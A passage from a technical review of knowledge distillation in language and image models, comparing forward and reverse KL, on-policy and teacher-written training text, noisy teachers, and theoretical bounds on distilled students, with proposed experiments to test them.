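A student that can't match its teacher is therefore always less certain than the teacher on average. If the teacher's entropy is 1.5 and the remaining KL is 0.3, the student's entropy is 1.8. This holds because, at a minimum of the loss, multiplying all the student's scores by a number close to 1 doesn't change the loss to first order. The scores therefore have the same average under the teacher's probabilities as under the student's, which makes the cross-entropy equal to the student's entropy.

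This theorem covers real networks, since it needs only a softmax output layer and a student that has reached a minimum. It also applies to ordinary training on text, where it implies that a model's entropy will equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that the two matched closely in OLMo 2 models of several sizes.

They prove no such theorem for reverse KL. In a toy model with 64 tokens, reverse KL usually lowered the student's entropy, but raised it when the student had too many contexts to learn or the teacher was too uncertain. When the student is already close to the teacher, the two divergences have almost the same gradient, so the choice between them matters only when the student is far from the teacher.

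A selective teacher can have a similar effect without reverse KL. Cha and Cho (2025) demonstrate this in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, using points scattered around eight centres. The student is a single Gaussian. When trained directly on the points, it covers all eight centres but puts most of its probability in the empty space between them. The teacher is a mixture of four Gaussians, which they sharpen until nearly all its samples come from one. A student distilled from this teacher models that region well but not the others.

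Cha and Cho measure precision by the average log-probability that the true distribution assigns to the student's samples, and coverage by the average log-probability that the student assigns to true samples. Distillation raised precision from −20.3 to −0.7 and lowered coverage from −2.6 to −42.5. They then repeated the test with language models, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the true distribution. They trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on that model's text, and 135-million-parameter students on text that the teacher generated at different temperatures.

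| Student's training text | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model's text, no teacher | −5.60 | −4.01 |
| Teacher's text, temperature 1 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Teacher's text, temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher's text, temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |

The gain in precision is large compared with the loss of coverage. But a student that always repeated one very probable sentence would also score well on precision, so higher precision doesn't show that the text was more useful. The experiment also covers only training from scratch on teacher-written text.

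Jin and colleagues show that reverse KL can make a student more certain than its teacher. On competition mathematics, their teacher was highly uncertain about 18.5% of tokens, compared with only 6.8% for a student that learned from it on-policy. At some of these tokens, a solution could reasonably go in several directions. When they added forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 percentage points for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The smallest student gained least, which is consistent with the idea that reverse KL suits small students, but three model sizes are weak evidence.

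They also report that reverse KL gives unstable feedback when the teacher is uncertain. In a toy test with 80 options, the student's top-ranked option changed about 7 times with a confident teacher and 84 times with an uncertain one. But the student received feedback on only one sampled option at a time, so the instability might come from the sampling rather than from reverse KL.

### Separating the divergence from the text

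Comparisons of on-policy distillation with training on teacher text usually change the divergence as well. Zucchet and Linderman separated the effect of the text source from that of the divergence by training a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on mathematics problems, using every combination of forward or reverse KL and student or teacher text.

Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with each of three teachers and whether the text came from the teacher or the student. Using the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. The low diversity that people often associate with on-policy distillation therefore comes from reverse KL. Each combination had only one run. The comparison also measured only entropy, so it doesn't show which combination solves the most problems.

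The choice of divergence matters more when the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information about the task in its prompt. The extra information makes the teacher more certain, and because the teacher is updated from the student, any entropy the student loses is also lost in the next teacher. In tests on chemistry questions, reverse KL made the student's entropy collapse, while a mixture of the two divergences kept it stable.

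### Averaging several teachers

The two divergences also combine teachers differently. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, consider a student that minimises its average divergence from several teachers with distributions $p_i$ and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. With forward KL, the best student is the ordinary average $\sum_i w_i p_i$. With reverse KL,

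$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g) - \log Z, \qquad g = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i^{w_i}$$

so the best student is $g$, the geometric average, which $Z$ rescales so that its probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two equally weighted teachers give the right one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.70. The geometric averages are $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} = 0.67$ for the right answer and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.22$ for the wrong one, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the right answer 0.75. Reverse KL, which leads to the geometric average, therefore keeps more of the first teacher's knowledge when the second teacher has none.

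If the second teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, the student gives it 0.46 under forward KL and 0.23 under reverse KL. A single confidently wrong teacher lowers this probability more under reverse KL because its very small probability multiplies the others. Di and colleagues prove that such a teacher can push the right answer's probability as close to zero as we like, however small its weight. Under forward KL, the probability can't fall below the good teacher's probability multiplied by its weight.

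They suggest treating the student's original version as another teacher, so the result can also apply to distillation from a single model. The result might explain why students often forget less with on-policy distillation. But both the benefit and the danger come from the divergence, not from who writes the text.

Long answers add another problem. In one of their examples, an expert with weight 0.9 gives the correct first token a probability of 0.99. If the first token is correct, the expert also gives one choice a probability of 0.99 at every later token, but if it is wrong, all continuations are equally likely. The second teacher always gives every token equal probability. The geometric average of whole answers slightly favours paths with many plausible continuations, and this advantage grows with length. By their formula, the correct first token has a probability of 0.98 when the answer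 is one token long, 0.85 at 40 tokens and 0.11 at 100. With forward KL, it is 0.94 at every length.

Di and colleagues suggest this may be why on-policy distillation becomes unstable on long answers. But the effect occurs only if the student takes later tokens into account when choosing the first one, and most implementations omit the part of the gradient that would make it do so. Without that part, a flexible student would average the teachers separately at each position and give the correct first token a probability of 0.98, however long the answer is.

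### When the teacher's text is enough

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, compare the two sources of text while keeping the goal the same. The goal is a low reverse KL between the student's and teacher's whole answers, and the student may be too small to copy the teacher. With $T$ answers and $M$ possible students, their guarantees have the form

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,P_T) \le C_{\text{app}}\min_{S'}\mathrm{KL}(P_{S'}\,\|\,P_T) + C_{\text{est}}\,\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{T}$$

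The minimum is over all possible students, so the first term measures how close the method comes to the best of them, and $C_{\text{app}}$ would ideally be 1. The second term is the error from limited data. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Who writes the text | What the teacher reveals | $C_{\text{app}}$ | $C_{\text{est}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | All probabilities | $B$ | $B$ |
| Teacher | All probabilities | $B$ | $B$ |
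| Teacher | Probability of the written token | $B_\infty$ | $B_\infty$ |
| Student | Probability of the written token | not known | at least $B_\infty m/\log(em)$ |

$B$ limits how much of a student's average divergence can come from rare answers with a very large divergence. The stricter limit $B_\infty$ ensures that no student writes any answer more than $e^{B_\infty}$ times as often as the teacher does. Both limits can grow in proportion to the length of the answers, so these guarantees depend on length.

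Training on the student's own text has no advantage over training on the teacher's in the worst case if the teacher reveals all its probabilities, and can be much worse if the teacher reveals only the probability of the written token. Here $m$ is the smallest of the number of tokens, the number of possible students and $e^{B_\infty}$. If $m$ is 1,000, the last row requires roughly 126 times as much data as the row above it, ignoring constant factors. For example, if the teacher gives one token out of 1,000 a much higher probability than the rest, that token appears almost immediately in the teacher's text, but a student that receives probabilities only for the tokens it writes may have to try hundreds of them to find it.

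This supports the principle that richer feedback helps, at least for student-written text. In experiments, however, Li and colleagues found that feedback on only the token the student wrote worked about as well as feedback on its 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. This is probably because their students already gave high probability to the tokens the teacher was likely to choose. The tokens in both models' top 16 carried 97–99% of each model's probability, so the student did not need to search the whole vocabulary.

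### How the usual objectives can fail

Liu, Wei and Zimmert also prove that a common way of training on student-written text can settle on a bad student even with full feedback. Their example has two possible students and two-token answers. For one choice of parameters, the good student has a reverse KL of 0.07 and the bad one has a reverse KL of 2.5.

On half the prompts, the bad student almost always starts with a word that the teacher rarely uses, then continues as the teacher would. The good student rarely starts with that word, but when it does, it continues very badly. If the bad student writes the training text, nearly all the answers to these prompts begin with that word. On those answers, the bad student's loss is 5 and the good student's is 20, so minimising the usual loss selects the bad student. The bad student then writes the next batch of text, and the same thing happens. If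 the first student is chosen at random, the probability that training ends with the bad student is at least one quarter, even after a large number of answers.

The remedy is to give less weight to text that the student being evaluated would rarely write. The weight at each position is the probability of the text so far under that student, divided by its probability under the student that wrote it, and capped at 1. The method also caps each answer's total loss at 1. In the example, the good student's bad continuation then adds less than 0.01 to its loss, and the good student ranks first by a wide margin.

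The proof covers the reverse, forward and mixed versions of KL, whether training uses only the latest text or all of it. But it assumes that training picks the better of two fixed students. Gradient descent could instead change the bad student's first word without changing the rest. The example shows that the usual objectives have no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that real training often fails this way.

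The theorem also doesn't support ordinary training on teacher text. Its method for full feedback minimises reverse KL on the teacher's text, again with a limit on each answer's loss, while developers normally use cross-entropy. Its method for feedback on single tokens relies on an earlier estimator that takes too much computation for practical use. The same earlier work proved that standard next-token training can do worse relative to the best student as answers get longer, although it used Hellinger distance instead of reverse KL. The teacher's text can therefore contain enough information even if the usual training method uses it poorly.

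### When the teacher makes random mistakes

Sriraman and colleagues prove a large advantage for on-policy learning in a setting where the student must match a perfect expert rather than its teacher. At each token, the teacher follows the expert with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise makes a random choice.

If $\eta$ is 5%, only 0.6% of the teacher's 100-token answers and about one in 28,000 of its 200-token answers contain no random choices. If one mistake spoils the rest of an answer, the teacher's text contains very few examples of the last part of a correct answer. On-policy, a student that has learned the beginning of the answer can generate it correctly, and the teacher then supplies the next token. That token follows the expert 95% of the time, however long the answer is.

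For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation, the bounds on the student's squared Hellinger distance from the expert are, up to constants,

$$\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}\,n} \ \text{ with the teacher's text,} \qquad \frac{\log M}{(1-\eta(1+\rho))^2\,n} \ \text{ on-policy}$$

where $H$ is the length of the answers, $n$ is their number and $\rho$ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any one token. With $\eta = 5\%$ and a very small $\rho$, the factor multiplying $\log M / n$ on-policy is about 1.1. With the teacher's text it is about 190 for 100 tokens and 32,000 for 200. A matching lower bound shows that no method that uses only the teacher's text can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

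The on-policy bound requires $\eta(1+\rho) < 1$, which guarantees that the expert's choice is still the teacher's most likely token. The student doesn't need to be given the noise level unless the expert's own choices are random, in which case the number of answers needed also grows with the square of their length.

The method in the proof assigns a weight to every possible student, which is impossible for neural networks. The experiments instead used gradient descent, with the student always writing its most likely token. The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step. The teacher made an error on 20% of tokens, and everything it wrote after its first error was random. Students trained with the new method reached perfect accuracy. Training on the teacher's text and standard on-policy distillation both failed completely. In standard on-policy distillation, the student samples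 its tokens, so it reproduces the noise in its own text. When the teacher made no errors, training on its text was fastest.

In an experiment on school mathematics problems, a student with 270 million parameters was trained from a teacher with a billion. At temperature 1, the teacher solved 60% of the problems, and every on-policy method did much better than training on the teacher's text. This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' theorem, because the student was smaller than the teacher. At temperature 4, the teacher solved none, and the student learned something only when trained by the new method with reverse KL.

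### Why the two results are compatible

Liu, Wei and Zimmert count a student as successful if it writes like its teacher, mistakes included, while Sriraman and colleagues require it to remove the mistakes. If the teacher chooses each token at random 5% of the time, an exact copy of it would meet the first standard, but only 0.6% of its 100-token answers would be free of random choices.

Foster and colleagues' theorem shows that the teacher's text is enough to copy the noisy teacher. The exponential number of examples is needed to recover the expert. Suppose two possible experts behave identically except at the 100th token of a correct answer. Their noisy versions differ only when the first 99 tokens are correct, which happens in about 0.6% of answers. The two noisy versions are therefore almost equally good copies of the teacher, but one expert always gets the last token right and the other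 always gets it wrong. Choosing the most likely token from a copy doesn't solve this, because the student has seen too few answers with the first 99 tokens correct to know which token the teacher is most likely to write next.

The advantage of on-policy learning also depends on how noisy the teacher is. If the teacher makes about one random choice per answer, the exponential factor is only about 2.7. Training on the student's own text should therefore help most when the teacher makes several scattered mistakes per answer but usually gives the right token the highest probability. If the teacher's most likely token is often wrong, the theorem gives no guarantee.

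### When on-policy distillation fails

Li and colleagues found that a teacher with higher scores can fail to improve its student. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 with each of two teachers. The first teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the student trained with it closed more than 80% of the gap in mathematics scores. The second was a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 that scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student trained with it didn't improve at all.

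They conclude that a teacher must work through problems in a similar way to the student and must know something the student hasn't learned. The second condition is hard to check in advance, because their main indicator of new knowledge is whether the teacher has had further reinforcement learning.

In another experiment, the model with the extra reinforcement learning became the student. When it learned from its own earlier version, it lost everything it had gained. When it learned from the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored slightly higher than the student, its score fell to almost the same level. The loss rewards agreement with the teacher on each token of the student's text, whether or not the final answer is correct.

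The failed teacher still gave a correct answer a better average score than an incorrect one in about 75% of random pairs, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the failed teacher's corrections at different positions partly cancel when training combines them into one gradient, but they haven't tested this.

Long answers are a further problem. Li and colleagues cut student-written answers at different points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher improved accuracy by 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000. Students learned best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable, and the instability started at the ends of the answers and spread towards the beginning.

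Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, found a similar pattern, with performance rising up to 9,000 tokens and falling at 39,000. Their teacher became less accurate and less confident as the student's text got longer, but remained much more confident when it continued its own text. So the student's text, and not length alone, seems to cause the teacher's decline.

They also try to prove that an uncertain teacher's feedback carries no information. This is true if the teacher gives every token the same probability, but for their bound they assume only that its entropy is high. A high-entropy teacher can still give a few tokens almost no probability, and its feedback is then very informative for a student that often writes one of them. The argument therefore needs another assumption about the student.

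### Which practices have a theorem?

The table gives the standing of each practice, including two that developers often combine.

| Practice | Standing |
|---|---|
| Using the student's text only because errors compound | Theory contradicts it if the student can copy the teacher exactly |
| Using the student's text to see past a teacher's random mistakes | Theorem, for a modified method |
| Minimising the usual loss on student-written text | Theory contradicts any general guarantee |
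| Asking the teacher for all its probabilities | Theorem for the worst case, but little benefit in Li and colleagues' tests |
| Using reverse KL for small students | Experiments only |
| Starting with the teacher's text, then switching to the student's | Experiments only |

Li and colleagues tested the last practice using a teacher that had given poor results with on-policy distillation alone. They first trained the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, which made its likely tokens more similar to the teacher's, then switched to on-policy distillation. This student did clearly better than one trained on-policy from the start, and the advantage lasted throughout training. But the first student had also received far more training data, so the test doesn't show whether switching is better than using the same resources on either kind of text alone.

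## What would turn these principles into theorems about real networks?

A theorem that settled whether distillation helps a real network would compare two students that differ only in their training targets. Write $R$ for expected error on new inputs, $\mathcal{A}$ for the training method, $S$ for a transfer set of $n$ inputs, $y$ for the labels and $p$ for the teacher's outputs. For a stated kind of data, student and teacher, the theorem would give a $\Delta > 0$ with

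$$\mathbb{E}\,R(\mathcal{A}(S, y)) - \mathbb{E}\,R(\mathcal{A}(S, p)) \ge \Delta$$

A theorem about efficiency would compare numbers of steps or examples instead. Either kind of theorem must specify which models it covers, because the independence result for agnostic distillation rules out a single finite formula that works for every pair of classes.

### What the theorem has to specify

The baseline for distillation is training on labels with the best settings. Suppose a distilled student has an error rate of 8%, an untuned label-trained student 12%, and a tuned one 7%. Distillation appears to lower the error rate by four points when compared with the untuned student, but its error rate is one point higher than the tuned student's.

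The inequality also requires a lower bound on the label-trained student's error. If the upper bounds are 10% for the distilled student and 30% for the label-trained one, their true errors could still be 6% and 5%.

Compression usually involves a student that can't represent its teacher. Suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2$, where the inputs are independent and each has variance 1. The teacher has learned this exactly, but the student can use only $x_1$. Under a theorem about exact recovery, the student's error would be zero after a couple of examples, but its mean squared error can't fall below 1.

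A theorem about real networks must allow for a teacher that makes mistakes. If the teacher calls every husky a wolf, and 5% of the photographs show huskies, a student that copies it will be wrong on at least 5% of photographs, however many it trains on. A proof that assumes the teacher outputs the true probabilities doesn't account for this error.

Results for unlimited data can also favor the wrong method for a finite dataset. If label training has an error of 5% plus $100\%/\sqrt{n}$ and distillation has an error of 6% plus $50\%/\sqrt{n}$, then distillation is better below 2,500 examples and worse above that. A theorem about the limit would show only that distillation is worse.

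The training algorithm matters because many students fit the same targets. One of them is a lookup table that stores the teacher's answers for the transfer set and returns arbitrary outputs for all other inputs. Any guarantee for new inputs therefore depends on which student the algorithm finds.

Finally, the theory has to model a student that learns its own features. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, a student with fixed random features gained nothing from an ensemble of ten models, while ordinary ResNet students gained at least two points. A theory with fixed features could even predict the wrong sign for the effect.

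Simon and colleagues would relax one of these requirements. They want a theory of deep learning to give accurate average-case predictions rather than rigorous worst-case bounds, to rest on well-tested assumptions, and to state where it fails. This is a reasonable alternative here, since a formula that predicted both students' errors to within half a point would establish a two-point gain without a worst-case bound. But the formula would need testing well outside the settings in which researchers developed it, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that few theories of deep learning extrapolate reliably that far. The exceptions include predictions of how the best learning rate changes with model size.

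### How complex are the teacher's outputs?

Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, prove a bound that allows for an imperfect teacher and a finite transfer set. It depends on how well the teacher's outputs suit the student. Let $K$ be a matrix that gives the similarity of each pair of training inputs according to the student. For a very wide network, this similarity is the inner product of the fixed features $\phi(x)$. If $Y$ is the list of targets, their supervision complexity is

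$$Y^\top K^{-1} Y$$

The complexity of the targets is low when similar inputs have similar targets. For example, suppose two photographs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 1 to themselves. The complexity is 1.1 if both targets are 1, but 10 if the targets are 1 and −1.

For two classes, the teacher's soft labels lie between −1 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the student's error rate is at most

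$$R_{\text{teacher}} + m_\gamma + \frac{2\sqrt{Y^\top K^{-1}Y} + 2}{\gamma n}\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}\,K} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term is the teacher's error rate. The second, $m_\gamma$, penalises a student that contradicts the teacher on the transfer set or agrees with it by a margin below $\gamma$. In the last two terms, $\mathrm{Tr}\,K$ is the sum of each input's similarity to itself, and $M$ grows only as $\gamma\sqrt{n}$.

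Some function fits the targets exactly and has a squared norm equal to the supervision complexity. Training with a penalty on the norm therefore never produces a function with a larger norm than this, and standard results limit how badly functions of small norm generalise. The teacher's error rate appears in the bound because the student can only be wrong where the teacher is wrong or the two disagree.

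The bound helps explain the effect of temperature. A higher temperature shrinks the targets, which lowers their complexity but also shrinks the student's margins. If all the targets halve, $\gamma$ has to halve too, and the third term doesn't improve. Softening therefore helps only if it changes the pattern of the targets to better fit the student's similarities. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that it does, because complexity fell as temperature rose even after they corrected for the size of the targets.

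As a guarantee, the bound is much weaker. Define the adjusted complexity as

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{Y^\top K^{-1}Y\;\mathrm{Tr}\,K}$$

If the student's outputs stay between −1 and 1, the bound can be below 100% only when $A$ is less than one half. For random labels of 1 and −1, $A$ is about 1 or more, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for a student trained on noise.

Harutyunyan and colleagues measured $A$ for a LeNet, an old and simple image network, on CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into two groups. They recalculated $K$ from the network's current weights at different stages of training, using 4,096 test images. At the start, both the true labels and the finished teacher's outputs were about as complex as random labels, which put the bound above 100%.

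Complexity is hard to measure at full scale. With 50,000 images and 100 classes, $K$ has five million rows and would take about 100 terabytes to store. The multiclass bound also multiplies the complexity term by the number of classes. The theorem keeps $K$ fixed, but the experiment had to recalculate it because the network was learning features.

The same measurements showed that outputs from early teacher checkpoints were much less complex. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore tried to improve the student by training it on a series of teacher checkpoints, matching each stage of its training to the same stage of the teacher's. This method closely resembles progressive distillation. The table gives test accuracy at the higher of the two temperatures they tried on each dataset. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

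| Teacher and student | Labels (%) | Finished teacher (%) | Matching checkpoints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 and LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 47.3 | 59.9 | 66.1 |
| ResNet-56 and ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 67.7 | 71.6 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-101 and VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 48.6 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| ResNet-101 and MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 58.5 | 61.6 | 62.0 |

Checkpoints helped most when the student did badly on labels. A developer doesn't need many of them. The LeNet's accuracy was 66.1% with a new checkpoint after every pass through the data, 65.4% with one every 16 passes and 61.3% with one every 128.

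These results support the advice more than the theory behind it, since checkpoints might help by revealing useful features, as they do in sparse parity. It is harder to fit into the bound the finding that students' final accuracy correlated strongly with how closely their similarity matrices matched the teacher's, but had no clear relationship with how often they agreed with the teacher on the training images.

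### Comparing whole training processes

*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* bounds a different quantity, the generalisation gap, which is a model's expected loss on new data minus its loss on its own training data. The main theorem is

$$\mathrm{gap}_S \le \mathrm{gap}_T + \sigma\sqrt{2K_n}$$

where $S$ is the student and $T$ the teacher. The distillation divergence $K_n$ is a KL divergence between two random processes. One produces the teacher's labels and a student trained on them, and the other produces real labels and a teacher trained on those. It is the sum of a dataset part, which measures how far the teacher's labels differ from real ones, and an algorithm part, which measures how far the two training procedures differ.

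The number $\sigma$ depends on the teacher's stability. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, and replacing one training example changes the teacher's loss on any input by at most $\beta$, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\left(2\beta + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With $\beta = 1/n$, a typical value for a stable method, $\sigma$ is $1.5/\sqrt{n}$, and the paper argues that this makes the bound informative. But $K_n$ can grow in proportion to $n$, which cancels the benefit of more data.

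Suppose the true probability of "wolf" is 0.7 for every photograph, but an overconfident teacher assigns that label 98% of the time. Each photograph then adds about 0.28 to $K_n$. The theorem allows the student's gap to exceed the teacher's by

$$1.5\sqrt{2 \times 0.28} \approx 1.1$$

The gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, whether there are a thousand photographs or a billion. Even with a perfectly stable teacher ($\beta = 0$), the bound would allow an increase of 0.37.

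Ordinary distillation is even worse, because $K_n$ is infinite. The student receives probabilities, but real labels name a single class, so no real dataset could match the student's. $K_n$ is also infinite if the student can learn a function that the teacher's training could never produce, which the paper assumes cannot happen. Estimating $K_n$ for real networks would require comparing distributions over millions of weights, and the paper reports no experiments.

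The paper derives an upper bound on $K_n$ for a linear model with Gaussian noise. The bound sensibly separates the teacher's errors, the effect of the student's smaller capacity, and the mismatch between the two models' randomness. The paper also gives a lower bound on the student's gap, but only for the distilled student, so it can't show that training on labels does worse.

### Using a student to understand its teacher

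*Generalization bounds via distillation* (Hsu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses distillation to bound the teacher's error. Standard generalization bounds for large networks are too loose to be useful, but if a simpler network gives almost the same outputs as the teacher, its tighter bound should also apply to the teacher.

Let $f$ be the original network and $g$ its distilled copy, and write $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ for their probabilities. When $f$ misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class $y$ a probability of at most one half. It follows that

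$$\Pr[f \text{ is wrong}] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-g(x)\|_1 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[1-g_y(x)]$$

The last term involves only the simple network, so it has a good bound. The first term measures how much the networks disagree and needs no labels, so a researcher can estimate it from as many extra inputs as computing time allows.

In the experiments, $g$ started as an exact copy of $f$, and training simplified it step by step while keeping its outputs close to those of $f$. For ResNets with error rates of 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.8% on MNIST, a standard bound on the gap was about $10^{15}$. Distillation reduced this bound by a factor of about $10^{10}$ with hardly any change in the errors, but the bound was still around $10^5$, and the gap can't exceed 1.

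The distilled bound reflects real properties of the networks. MNIST networks of widths 64, 256 and 1,024 performed similarly, but the bound made them look very different before distillation and nearly identical afterwards.

The guarantee also depends on where the extra inputs come from. Hsu and colleagues prove that it is enough to draw half of them completely at random and make the rest by adding noise to training images. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1, their formula gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.996, so the two networks would have to agree on images that are almost pure noise. Fresh unlabelled photographs would avoid this problem.

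This bound holds for any training method, so it covers networks that learn their own features, which the bound based on supervision complexity does not. But it bounds the teacher's error, and doesn't show that a distilled student is better than one trained on labels.

### Converting one principle into a testable claim

Of all the working principles, "soft labels reduce gradient noise" may be the easiest to turn into a theorem, because the reduction at a single step already holds for any network. Compared with the true probabilities, a hard label adds

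$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J^\top \Sigma J\big)$$

to the gradient's variance, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the student's scores with respect to its weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the label. But developers care about the whole of training. A useful claim would be that a student with soft labels reaches a given validation loss in a fraction $\rho$ of the steps that label training needs.

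Xie and colleagues supply a formula for $\rho$ in the convex case. Their result on averaged weights implies that after $t$ steps, the loss exceeds its minimum by about $\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}C)/(2t)$, where $H$ is the curvature and $C$ the gradient noise. If $C'$ is the noise with soft labels,

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}C')}{\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}C)}$$

Both rates are exact limits rather than upper bounds, so the comparison is a real one, though only for this form of SGD.

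To test the formula on a network, a researcher has to vary the label noise and nothing else. Existing experiments don't quite do this. In one simulation, Xie and colleagues changed the label variance by scaling the true weights, which also changes the targets and the curvature. In their GPT-2 experiment, they varied the text itself. Morad and colleagues came closer by comparing hard labels, the true probabilities, and the true probabilities with two levels of added noise. Less noisy targets gave a lower and steadier error on new data.

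A cleaner design would treat a trained language model's probabilities as the truth. For each position in real text, the researcher samples $m$ next tokens from that model and trains a smaller student on the average of their one-hot vectors. With $m = 1$ the target is a hard label, and as $m$ grows it approaches the full soft label. The expected target is the same for every $m$, but the label covariance is $\Sigma/m$. The researcher must draw new samples each time a position is used in training. Otherwise the student could memorise them, and $m$ would affect what it learns as well as how noisy its training steps are.

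We can predict in advance that the number of steps is proportional to $a + b/m$, where $b$ comes from label noise and $a$ from the noise that remains with soft labels. In the earlier example of a student that lacks one of its teacher's features, the variance was 0.24 for the labels and 0.09 for the teacher's predictions, so $a = 0.09$ and $b = 0.15$.

| Labels averaged ($m$) | Predicted steps, relative to hard labels |
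|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.41 |
| Full soft label | 0.38 |

For a network, the researcher would estimate $a$ and $b$ from gradients in a pilot run, which is difficult because both depend on the curvature. It would be easier to fit them to the runs with hard labels and full soft labels, then predict the runs in between. This would test the shape of the relationship but not its size.

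Several assumptions need checking. One is that the loss is roughly bowl-shaped late in training, which the researcher can test by checking whether the gradient and curvature at one checkpoint predict the loss a few hundred steps later. Another is that all the students reach the same solution. If the loss rises along the straight line between two students' final weights, they have probably found different solutions, and counting steps no longer measures speed alone. Because $J$ changes as the network learns features, the noise estimates also need repeating at several checkpoints.

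Applying the result to real labels also requires checking that the average of $J^\top(p-y)$ over held-out data is close to zero, where $p$ is the teacher's prediction. If it isn't, the teacher pulls the student in the wrong direction as well as reducing the noise. When the labels come from the teacher itself, the average is zero by design.

Suppose the measured assumptions hold and the predicted fraction for full soft labels is 0.38. A measured fraction of 0.9 over several random starts would refute the claim for that network. A student that trains quickly on full soft labels but no faster with $m = 16$ than with $m = 1$ would also refute it, because averaging 16 samples should already give nearly all the benefit. Some other property of the probabilities would then have to explain the gain. Very large batches offer a further check, because they remove most of the noise for every student,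 so all students should then need about the same number of steps.

### Testing assumptions and testing conclusions

Xie and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment tests their prediction of how many steps are saved. They did not measure whether the teacher's gradients were less noisy or pointed in the right direction on average, so the prediction could be correct for another reason. For example, the teacher might reveal useful features more often on difficult text.

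Safaryan and colleagues tested an assumption by comparing their gradient formula with the true gradient. This comparison provides little evidence about whether the student trained faster, because even a formula that is accurate for each step doesn't establish the combined effect of many steps.

Measuring a theorem's assumptions and its prediction in the same training runs would provide stronger support. If the prediction holds where an assumption fails, either the theorem doesn't need that assumption or something else causes the gain. If the prediction fails although every measured assumption holds, the theorem is still true, so the network must violate an assumption that nobody measured. For Xie and colleagues' result, the first assumption to suspect is the limit of infinitely many steps. They leave results for a finite number of steps, and for loss surfaces where gradient descent can get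 stuck, to future work.
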